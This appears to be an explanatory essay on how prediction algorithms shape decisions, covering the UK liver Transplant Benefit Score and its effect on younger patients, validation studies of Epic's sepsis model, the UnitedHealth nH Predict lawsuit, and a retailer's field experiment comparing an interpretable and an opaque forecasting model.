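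In 2013, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the system, set up a group to find a better way to offer livers. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe how statisticians used past patients to simulate three rankings: by survival without a transplant, by survival after one, and by the difference between the two. Ranking by the difference gave the fewest deaths and the most years of life in the simulations, and this measure became the Transplant Benefit Score.

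When an adult donor's liver now becomes available after brain death, the process works like this:

1. The most urgent patients and several special groups, such as children with a certain liver cancer, get the first offers.
2. If none of them takes the liver, software picks one of two lists at random. It has a 90% chance of picking the main list, for patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, and a 10% chance of picking a list of patients with less common conditions, who rank by waiting time.
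3. On the main list, the software keeps patients with a suitable blood group whose weight is within 20 kg of the donor's. It calculates each one's score for this particular liver.
4. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and the patient's centre has 45 minutes to reply.
5. If the centre declines, the offer passes to the next patient. After seven named patients have declined because of a problem with the donor or the organ, all centres receive the offer at once and may choose their own patient.

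Livers from donors after circulatory death still go to a local centre first, where doctors choose.

The 2018 reform replaced local lists with a national one, need with predicted benefit, and the doctors' choice with a computed ranking. Because these changes happened together, comparing results before and after the reform can't separate the effect of automation from the effects of the other two changes.

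### How the score works

The score compares two predictions:

score = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years without a transplant

NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as this difference but doesn't mention the five-year limit in its policy. Narayanan and colleagues explain that the developers chose five years because they didn't have ready access to data for longer periods.

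The policy lists the score's inputs, which are 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor. The patient facts include age, type of liver disease, five blood results, kidney support and the year of joining the list. Some, such as the number and size of tumours, apply only to patients with liver cancer. The donor facts include age, cause of death and diabetes. An earlier version of the score used 28 inputs.

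Take two invented patients, Anna, who is 30, and Brian, who is 65. The real models average over many possible outcomes, but suppose for simplicity that each patient's survival is known exactly:

| | Anna, 30 | Brian, 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 3 years | 9 months |
| Survival with this liver | 30 years | 12 years |
| Survival with this liver that the score counts | 5 years | 5 years |
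| Score | 2 years (730 days) | 4.25 years (1,551 days) |
| Gain over a whole lifetime | 27 years | 11.25 years |

Brian gets the offer, although Anna would gain more than twice as many years.

Ranking Brian first is still defensible. He will die within nine months without a transplant, whereas Anna has three years in which another liver may become available, and if one does, they both live. The argument weakens if new patients like Brian keep being ranked above her until she is too ill for surgery.

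Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, found the same pattern in more realistic cases. They took the ages and blood results of 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, added representative synthetic data, and calculated what the score would predict:

| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
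|---|---|---|
| UKELD (severity of disease) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by the earlier measure, but the typical older patient's score was nearly twice as high. Almost all of the difference comes from predicted survival without a transplant, because the five-year limit makes survival after a transplant look about the same for everyone. As Narayanan and colleagues point out, the score therefore mostly measures need, although its developers had promoted it as also accounting for survival after a transplant.

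Older patients may die sooner than younger ones with the same blood results. But Attia and colleagues warn that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data could make the predictions inaccurate. One likely difficulty is that the sickest patients tend to get transplants, so nobody observes how long they would have lived without one.

### Fewer early deaths and a wider age gap

In the scheme's first two years, according to Allen and colleagues, deaths on the waiting list fell and patients lived longer from the day they joined it, without any loss of survival after transplant. Allen and Taylor work for NHS Blood and Transplant, but the organisation's later monitoring supports the early result. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* gives these figures for adults on the non-urgent list:

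| Joined the list | Transplant within a year | Died or became too ill within a year | Died or became too ill within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 11% | 14% |
| 2015/16 | 67% | 10% | 12% |
| 2016/17 | 71% | 11% | not given |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 6% | 9% |
| 2019/20 | 70% | 8% | 9% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 12% | 14% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 9% | 11% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 9% | 12% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 8% | 13% (first half of the year only) |

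The improvement in one-year deaths has mostly lasted, apart from the first year of the pandemic, but the improvement at two years has nearly disappeared. The formula isn't clearly to blame, because the share of patients who get a transplant has fallen by about ten percentage points since 2019/20. One-year deaths stayed below their old level despite fewer transplants, as one would expect if livers were going to the people closest to death.

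The review also breaks the results down by age. Combining its quarterly figures gives the share of each age group that had a transplant within a year:

| Age | Joined in 2016/17 | Joined in 2018/19 | Joined in 2023/24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 39 | 69% | 65% | 49% |
| 40 to 49 | 69% | 59% | 54% |
| 50 to 59 | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| 60 or over | 73% | 83% | 72% |

The gap between the age groups with the highest and lowest figures was four percentage points before the scheme and 24 points in its first year. It was about as wide five years later. The gap opened before the pandemic, so the pandemic can't have caused it. The figures count transplants by every route, so livers that doctors themselves allocated didn't close the gap.

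Attia and colleagues report that after the change, death rates fell overall in the short term and became about equal across ages, so a lower chance of a transplant didn't necessarily mean a higher chance of death. If the aim is to prevent deaths on the list, the change succeeded. It disadvantaged younger patients mainly through longer waits, which agediscrimination.info puts at an average of 156 days more than for patients over 60.

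Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, went further than other critics, telling the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant rejected a similar claim about people under 40. In a reply that Narayanan and colleagues print, it said that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 by other routes. So the score doesn't exclude younger patients, but about two-thirds of the recipients in that age group got their livers by other routes.

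### Revisions to the score

The best-documented error concerned cancer. For about the first three years, patients with liver cancer rarely received livers through the score, because it predicted that they would live longer without a transplant than otherwise identical patients without cancer. The developers had built separate models for the two groups from different data. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the cancer patients in the data were younger or healthier in other ways. A reader commenting on their essay argued that young people with cancer often have more stable livers, citing a defence of the score, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023). Even so, adding cancer to a patient's record shouldn't increase that patient's predicted survival.

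NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates in October 2022, as it had agreed to do before the launch. In May 2023 it stopped counting whether patients without cancer were in hospital. Narayanan and colleagues write that the 2022 revision left the age problem in place, which fits the wide gap among patients who joined the list in 2023/24. In late 2025, the organisation's statisticians were still helping to evaluate changes from a formal review of the scheme.

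### A published formula that few can predict

The Transplant Benefit Score is opaque because it is complex. It isn't secret, and researchers can inspect the weights in its regression models. But to predict her patient's rank, a surgeon would need 16 facts about the patient, six about a donor who may still be alive, and the scores of everyone else on the list. With UKELD, she could at least see that worse blood results meant a higher score.

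The documents don't always make the formula easier to understand. The October 2025 policy still lists being in hospital as an input, but doesn't mention that it no longer counts for patients without cancer. NHS Blood and Transplant's technical papers describe predictions relative to a baseline patient, such as a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related liver disease who joined the list in 2006. Statisticians can use predictions in this form, but they probably won't help a patient who wants to know her chances.

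Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, was one such patient. She found out by accident that the score existed, according to Narayanan and colleagues' account of the *Financial Times* investigation. Her liver doctors lacked basic knowledge of it, and when she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She eventually found a web calculator, built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team, that showed her how strongly the score favoured older patients.

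A calculator like this removes much of the practical opacity without simplifying the formula. A patient can change the age from 31 to 65, keep everything else the same and see the score rise. Harrison also co-wrote *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), which argues that patients and clinicians should be able to understand the basis of such decisions.

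Younger patients have a practical reason to want to know how the score works. Suppose a 35-year-old's centre offers her a liver from a donor after circulatory death. She could accept the higher risk of failure or wait for a better liver allocated by the score. Waiting makes sense only if an offer is likely, and neither she nor her surgeon can judge that without knowing how age affects the score. Attia and colleagues found that many younger patients would need a UKELD above 60 before an offer became likely, while for some older patients an offer could become likely below 49, the usual minimum for a transplant.

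A formula's complexity can also distract people from a simple choice in its design. In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group warned through official channels that stopping the prediction at five years would understate how much younger patients stood to gain. To raise this objection, the group needed to know what the formula predicted, but not its weights. Public descriptions of the score have focused on its inputs, and the current policy lists all 22 without mentioning the five-year limit.

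The cancer error was harder to see because it didn't show in the weights of either model. Researchers found it only when they compared predictions for similar patients with and without cancer.

### Refusal and appeal

Surgeons have full discretion to accept or refuse a liver, and they often refuse. The typical donor's liver was offered to two named patients before someone accepted it or it left the ranking. One patient received 34 offers. A surgeon may refuse a liver because it is too old or too fatty for her patient, so a refusal doesn't necessarily mean she distrusts the ranking.

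But a centre can accept a named offer only for the patient named. A surgeon who thinks another of her patients needs the liver more can't give it to him, even if the first patient declines. She can only pass it to the next person in the ranking.

Doctors choose the patient for some livers. In the scheme's first 90 months, NHS Blood and Transplant counted 2,389 livers that went to named patients on the main list. Another 777 were transplanted after they could not be placed through the ranking and centres could choose the recipients. Livers donated after circulatory death made up about a quarter of all transplants. These routes let a doctor help a younger patient whose score is too low, but often with a liver that others have refused or that carries a higher risk.

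Mehew and colleagues found that after the reform, the odds of a liver from a donor after brain death going unused were 24% higher, once they allowed for differences between donors. The ranking probably wasn't the cause, because the odds also rose, by 27%, for livers from donors after circulatory death, and the rules for those hadn't changed.

Appeals are even more limited. The policy mentions arrangements for exceptional cases, but Narayanan and colleagues report that doctors can't override a score and patients can't appeal against one. Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation*, counted 149 appeals to the panel between 2011 and 2020. These appeals concerned whether patients who fell outside the standard criteria could join the waiting list, and a successful appeal didn't move anyone up it. The California ventilator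 plan at least allowed a doctor to argue that the triage team had applied the rule wrongly.

### One rule for the whole country

When every centre uses one formula, its mistakes affect patients at every centre at once. The cancer error did this, as did an untested software change in September 2019, which altered how many patients appeared in the rankings until staff removed it eight days later. Under the old system, a centre with poor judgement would have harmed mainly its own patients, and a neighbouring centre might have judged differently.

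Uniformity also makes mistakes easier to correct. The October 2022 update changed the estimates for the whole country on a single day, whereas persuading the doctors at seven adult transplant centres to change their habits could take years.

It also makes some mistakes easier to find. About 140 people aged 25 to 39 joined the list in 2023/24, or roughly 20 for each centre. If doctors at one centre had begun to pass over younger patients, so that 49% of them got a transplant within a year instead of 69%, the centre would have done about 10 transplants in this group instead of 14. Nobody could tell that drop from bad luck. Across the country, the same drop would mean about 69 transplants instead of 97, which is hard to miss. If some centres had favoured the young and others the old, the errors would have cancelled out in the national figures but still affected patients at each centre.

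The near-equality of 2016/17 may therefore hide unfairness within centres, but it suggests that doctors as a group weren't holding back livers from younger adults before the formula began to.

Researchers can also test a formula in ways they can't test a doctor. Attia and colleagues ran the score on patients from as far back as 2002, long before it existed, and compared old and young people who were equally ill. Researchers can't have the surgeons of 2016 rank 1,808 patients again with only the ages changed. The surgeons' reasons for choosing one patient over another were at least as opaque as the score, and far less of their reasoning is on record.

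## Proprietary scores for sepsis and for rehabilitation stays

A proprietary score can influence care even if no clinician trusts it, because managers decide whether to install it and what staff must do with its output. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before outside researchers had tested it, and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in the first independent test. Patients' families accuse the insurer UnitedHealth of making staff keep to a program's predictions of how long patients should stay in a nursing facility. UnitedHealth denies that the program decides coverage, and no court has yet ruled on this.

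### Scores that a nurse can add up

Patients with sepsis tend to do better if doctors treat them early, so hospitals screen for it. Some use published scores. The three-point triage card closely resembles one called qSOFA (quick SOFA). qSOFA counts a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less as low, and gives the third point for any altered mental state, not only confusion. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which is common in British hospitals, combines seven measurements to detect any serious deterioration, including from sepsis.

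Both scores are easy to work out for a patient who is feverish but alert:

| Measurement | Result | qSOFA points | NEWS points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 24 | 1 | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 96 | 1 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | 0 |
| Pulse | 115 | not counted | 2 |
| Temperature | 38.5°C | not counted | 1 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | not counted | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | None | not counted | 0 |
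| Total | | 2 | 8 |

Two points on qSOFA mean high risk if the patient may have an infection, and a NEWS of 7 or more calls for an emergency assessment. As with the card, a nurse can see which measurements produced the points.

A published score can be inaccurate. International guidelines advise hospitals not to rely on qSOFA alone for screening, because it misses too many cases. But outsiders can test it, and the researchers who proposed it in 2016 had already checked it against records from 165 hospitals besides the 12 where they developed it. In *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis*, NEWS, a general score, performed about as well in adult primary care patients as two models built for sepsis, at least on the study's secondary outcomes.

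### The first independent test of Epic's model

Epic Systems sells electronic record software to hospitals. In 2018 it released a sepsis model that runs inside that software and regularly recalculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient, using data such as vital signs, laboratory results and drug orders. Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The formula was a weighted sum, so the model was opaque mostly because Epic kept the details secret.

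Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the scores of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals with what later happened to them. The patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and developed sepsis in 7% of them. A score of 6 or more counted as an alert:

| | Alert | No alert |
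|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The model flagged only 33% of the stays with sepsis, and only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. Its area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, was 0.63. Epic's documents gave figures between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

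Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics in 660 of the 843 cases that the model caught, so even the correct alerts were often of little use. An alert might have sped up treatment in the other 183 cases, which is one case for every 38 stays with an alert.

Epic replied that hospitals should tune the model before using it, and that Michigan's threshold suited a team that wanted to flag as many potential cases as possible. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed more than 67% of the sepsis cases. The area under the curve covers all possible thresholds, so the choice of 6 as the threshold can't explain why the area was low.

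Different definitions of sepsis explain some of the gap. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, published by IHPI, a University of Michigan health policy institute, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise about whether and when a patient became septic.

### A score that followed the doctors

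Timing matters because the first model treated antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. If a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the score could rise in response. The model would then look accurate in a study, although its score gave the doctor no new information.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much this mattered in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They measured accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores:

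| Scores included | Area under the curve | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians also ordered a related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians had acted, the model did no better than chance. Part of the decline may have occurred because the software had less information about each patient early in the stay. But in 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the researchers' formal criteria for sepsis.

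This could also mislead staff about the model's quality. A nurse who often sees a high score soon after a doctor orders antibiotics may think the score independently confirms the doctor's judgment. qSOFA and NEWS can't create this impression in the same way, because drug orders don't add points to them.

### The revised model

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on the same patients at four American health systems, in 227,091 hospital encounters. For each model, they set the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site:

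| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The revised version also remained fairly accurate when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis (0.80 to 0.90). It still produced many false alarms, and staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours.

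Staff could see the revised model's alerts during the study, but not the old model's, which may have made the revised model look better than it was. An alert might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis. The researchers think this effect was small, because recorded sepsis rates didn't change after the revised model came into use.

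Local testing remains important because the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold could miss many patients whom Michigan's would catch.

In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) show how much the model's measured performance depends on whether it is judged by stay or by hourly prediction. They studied 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, using the version of the model without local adjustment. When they judged each stay by its highest relevant score, the area under the curve was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, it was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

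The second method is closer to what staff experience. If a patient without sepsis triggers alerts on three different days, the first method counts one false alarm, although staff have to respond to three. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for this reason. In the Boston data, muting them for eight hours lowered the area under the curve to 0.53, probably because early false alarms caused later, more useful alerts to be muted.

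The revision also made the score more accurate but harder to explain, so disclosure would achieve less. Publishing the first version would have let anyone check its weights, including the one for antibiotics. The revised version uses 66 inputs, and few people could follow how its trees combine them even if Epic published everything.

### Adoption before independent evidence

Epic said that 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using its first model by 2021. Fierce Healthcare reports that the Michigan researchers described their study as the first independent validation, three years after the model's release. Hospitals had good reasons to switch the model on, because it was part of record software they already had and American quality measures rewarded early treatment of sepsis.

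Hospitals may also have taken the model's wide adoption as proof that it worked. A hospital manager who knows that hundreds of other hospitals use a score might reasonably assume that some of them have checked it. But if all 170 customers relied on Epic's own figures, the number of customers added no evidence. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because none of these studies asked purchasers why they chose the model. Wong and colleagues do note in their 2026 paper that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients.

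Secrecy made the model harder to check but didn't prevent checking. The Michigan team needed only the stored scores and the patients' records, which any large hospital with the model had. Epic also disputes that the formula was secret, saying that customers' administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, and that accuracy figures were on a website for customers. If so, the hospitals that bought the model could inspect it, but most independent researchers and patients could not, and administrators' access would be little help to a nurse on a night shift.

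In an editorial published with the 2021 study, researchers from the University of California, San Francisco, and Kaiser Permanente compared local testing of models to adapting national guidelines, which hospitals already pay clinicians to do. The researchers argued that hospitals should likewise support data scientists who can evaluate models. On this view, managers had scrutinized the software less than they would a guideline.

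According to Epic's figures, more than 100 organisations still used the first model in August 2025, although several studies had found it inaccurate and the revision had been available for three years. Another 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the revised version.

### How staff responded to the alerts

There is much less evidence about what nurses and doctors did when a sepsis alert appeared. Wong and colleagues warned in 2021 of alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after too many warnings, but they inferred the risk from the number of alerts. Tuttle and colleagues also expect alert fatigue, but clinicians in their study couldn't see the scores.

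Doctors override most drug alerts, so alert fatigue is a reasonable prediction. At Michigan's threshold, a nurse who checked every flagged patient would have found no sepsis in seven out of eight. She might start to ignore the alerts without having any opinion of the formula, and would probably respond the same way to a published score with as many false alarms.

Staff may respond better when the hospital makes someone responsible for acting. In one randomised trial in an emergency department, sepsis warnings went to the treating clinicians and a pharmacist, and patients received antibiotics sooner. At another hospital, the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower after the first Epic model came into use, but this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in care could explain the difference. Neither result shows that staff believed in the score, since a pharmacist whose job is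 to answer alerts will do so whether or not they trust it.

Hospitals came to depend on the models. A cleaner test of Epic's revision would have run both versions silently, so that alerts couldn't influence doctors. Wong and colleagues couldn't do this in their 2026 study because the four health systems relied on the alerts for patient care. Kamran and colleagues report that a hospital operations committee at Michigan had chosen the threshold of 6 for alerts.

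### What nH Predict estimated

UnitedHealth is the parent company of the largest health insurer in the United States. It runs Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the federal insurance programme for older Americans. These plans pay for rehabilitation in a nursing facility after a hospital stay, but only while the patient qualifies.

nH Predict is a program from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020 and renamed Home & Community Care in 2024. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from a newsletter critical of insurers, describes how it works. The program compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

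Suppose the tool estimates a 17-day stay for a woman with a broken hip. Her family could use that figure to prepare for her return home. The insurer could also stop paying on day 17, and she would then have to appeal, pay for herself or leave. UnitedHealth says it uses the estimates to help families prepare, while the plaintiffs allege that it uses them to decide when to stop paying.

An accurate estimate can still be a poor limit. If the median stay needed by patients like her is 17 days, half of them need longer. Her doctor might know why she may need more time, for example that she lives alone up two flights of stairs or that an infection has set her back a week.

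The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The complaint attributes the decision to end his coverage to nH Predict, a claim no court has yet examined.

### Pressure to keep to the prediction

The claims about staff matter most for trust. Citing internal documents, the health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the program predicted, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The complaint alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who missed such targets, according to WSFL's *UnitedHealth sued for allegedly using AI to deny elderly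 patients care*.

A 1% target would leave very little room for judgement. If an employee had 100 patients whose predicted stays averaged 17 days, the predicted total would be 1,700 days. If the target applied to that total, the actual stays could exceed it by only 17 days. One patient who needed 18 extra days would make the employee miss the target, unless other patients left earlier than predicted.

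If the reports are accurate, high reliance on the program would be weak evidence that employees trusted it. Managers do not need to threaten employees into following advice they already believe. The target would suggest that managers expected some staff to depart from the predictions, although it could also have been meant to make decisions more uniform. Stays that closely matched the predictions might then make the program look accurate, even though employees had ended the stays to match.

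An insurer could apply the same pressure without AI by printing a table of expected stays for each injury and disciplining staff who exceeded it. Software makes this easier because it can give each patient a separate figure and compare it with the actual stay every day. Families may also find a personal estimate harder to dispute than a table they can read, especially if nobody will explain how the program calculated it. Employees might accept an unexplained score more willingly if colleagues vouched for it, but an insurer that set a target would not need that endorsement to get them to comply.

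### The 90% figure

News reports often repeat the complaint's claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that ended in the patient's favour, and according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800 denials. The true error rate could be far below 90%, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but it could also be high, because many patients with good cases may be too ill to appeal.

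In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found a similar pattern in a related decision, whether a patient may enter a nursing facility at all. According to PALTmed's summary, *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95% appealed SNF admission denials* (2026), 19 companies denied 12% of requests in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the companies reversed 95% of the appealed denials, so at least 17% of all denials were reversed (0.18 × 0.95).

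naviHealth handled about half of the requests in the inspector general's data and denied 14% of them, according to DistilINFO, and plans reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. These figures raise doubts about its reviews, but they concern admission and not the length of a stay, so they don't measure the accuracy of nH Predict.

### UnitedHealth's denial and the lawsuit in 2026

UnitedHealth says the lawsuit is based on a mistake about what the program does. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, told Becker's that the tool is "a guide" to the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions depend on federal criteria and the terms of the patient's plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

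The families filed the case in November 2023. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim held that federal law barred several of their claims but let two go ahead, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The main question now is whether the company kept that promise, so the plaintiffs could win even if the program's estimates were accurate.

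The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) settled what evidence UnitedHealth must hand over. The magistrate judge ordered the company to produce documents on:

- how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions
- its review by the company's internal AI Review Board
- the savings that UnitedHealth expected on care after hospital stays
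- the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about that care, from November 2017 onwards

UnitedHealth doesn't have to reveal the program's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, because the judge wasn't persuaded that they were relevant to the breach-of-contract claim. The plaintiffs can still learn how managers used the program. For this dispute, the staff records are probably more useful than the source code, which could show how the program arrived at 17 days but not what happened to an employee who approved 25.

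The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The judge cited this finding to explain why older documents were relevant, and did not rule on what caused the rise. naviHealth brought its own reviewers and procedures as well as nH Predict, so the rise can't be attributed to nH Predict alone.

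No trial has taken place. In a further order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 14 September 2026 to submit expert evidence for treating the case as a class action. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, opposes UnitedHealth's attempt to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The court has not decided whether coordinators and doctors were free to depart from nH Predict's estimates.

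## A retailer's staff given an explainable and an unexplained model

Employees of a fashion company accepted more recommendations from a model they couldn't interpret than from one they could, at least when they felt very uncertain about a decision. They also made better decisions with the unexplained model. But colleagues had helped to develop and test that model, so opacity may not have been the main reason for its success. In online experiments that changed only how a model was presented, hiding its workings did not clearly change how closely people followed its ordinary predictions.

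### Two models for stocking shops

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment with allocators, the employees who decide how many products to send to each store. The company was Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, according to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article from MIT's business school. Allocators could overrule the software, so their acceptance of it is better evidence of reliance than the behaviour of staff who must meet a target.

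For half of the decisions, the recommendation came from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, and for the other half from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and other information, such as promotions and holidays. Both were software, so the experiment compares an open rule with an opaque one, unlike the studies that compare a machine with a person.

The simple model is about as easy to follow as a triage card:

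forecast = a × last week's sales + b × sales the week before + c × sales the week before that

Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a store sold 4, 10 and 6 handbags in those weeks, starting with the most recent. The forecast is 2 + 3 + 1.2, or 6.2, so the model recommends about six. The machine-learning model might also recommend six, but an allocator couldn't trace that figure back to particular sales.

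When allocators felt very uncertain, they accepted the machine-learning model's recommendations more often and performed better with them, although the two models were about equally accurate. Brown reports that when allocators overruled the simple model, stores ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and earned less revenue. Her article does not give the size of these effects.

Uncertainty probably matters because an allocator who is sure how many bags a store will sell has little use for either model. One who isn't sure has to decide how much to rely on the recommendation. A triage nurse with two similar patients is in much the same position.

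### Correcting the model they understood

To find out why the simple model did worse, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees. Ten were decision makers, two were managers and two had developed the algorithms.

The interviews suggested that allocators engaged in what DeStefano and colleagues call overconfident troubleshooting. Both models made recommendations that conflicted with allocators' initial judgements. When the simple model did so, allocators tried to work out where it had gone wrong. They made up stories linking the inputs to the recommendation, and often overruled the recommendation based on those stories.

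An allocator who expects the store to need ten handbags might notice that last week's sales of four were unusually low. She remembers a snowstorm, decides that the store would otherwise have sold ten, and puts ten into the formula instead of four. The forecast rises from 6.2 to 9.2, so she sends nine bags. The snow may have kept customers away. But if the store usually sells six or seven, the ten it sold the week before were the exception, and she has sent two or three bags that another store could have sold.

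She cannot correct the unexplained model in this way. She can still use her own judgement to reject its recommendation, but only as a whole.

Some of this troubleshooting was surely sensible, because the simple model ignored holidays and promotions. An allocator who knew a sale was about to start had good reason to send more stock. Still, the drop in performance suggests that harmful corrections outweighed useful ones.

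Staff adjustments can also help. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, a research overview in *Management Science*, describes a large field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues (2025) at an American car parts chain. Letting staff adjust the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average. The gains were greatest for certain kinds of product, including those with little sales history. Unlike Tapestry's allocators, who overruled the algorithm's result, these staff changed only an input.

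### Colleagues' approval instead of reasons

Allocators also knew that their peers had helped develop and test the machine-learning model. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing the algorithm". Social proof is the tendency to follow other people in an ambiguous situation because we assume they know more about it. An allocator who can't judge a recommendation can still reason that people who do her job have tried the model and found it useful.

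This approval took the place of an explanation, but it only gives the allocator reason to think the model is generally good. An explanation of a particular recommendation might show her that the recommendation is bad. If the software has treated a closed store as one with no demand, her colleagues' earlier approval won't help her notice.

The colleagues' approval was still some evidence, because they had worked on the model and seen it tested. It was better evidence than the popularity of Epic's first sepsis model, which hospitals could have adopted just because others had.

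Later research gives some support to the idea that human involvement makes people more willing to use an algorithm, although it doesn't repeat the Tapestry experiment. The *Management Science* overview describes an experiment by Greiner and colleagues (2025) in which people estimated Airbnb prices. They relied more on an algorithm if they read that it incorporated human expertise, particularly when their pay didn't depend on performance. In a field experiment by Yang and colleagues (2025), involving a human adviser made clients more likely to take up AI-based financial advice, especially on riskier investments, although the adviser didn't improve the quality of the advice.

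The same overview also reports that drivers for a ride-sharing company were less likely to follow an algorithm's advice on where to go when other drivers' actions contradicted it. A nurse who sees experienced colleagues dismiss a score may likewise conclude that she should.

At Tapestry, the peers' involvement makes it hard to isolate the effect of opacity. The opaque model had the peers' support and also used more information, so allocators may have relied on it because they thought it was more competent. Brown quotes the researchers, who attribute its acceptance to the "combination of peer involvement" and the allocators' inability to question the model. To separate peer involvement from opacity, an experiment would also need an open model that peers had tested and an opaque one that they hadn't. The interviews can't separate these effects, because they record how ten decision makers explained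 their own behaviour.

### Reliance on a model that deserved it

Tapestry's allocators did better when they accepted the opaque model's advice, so they mostly did not over-rely on it, although they may have accepted some bad recommendations.

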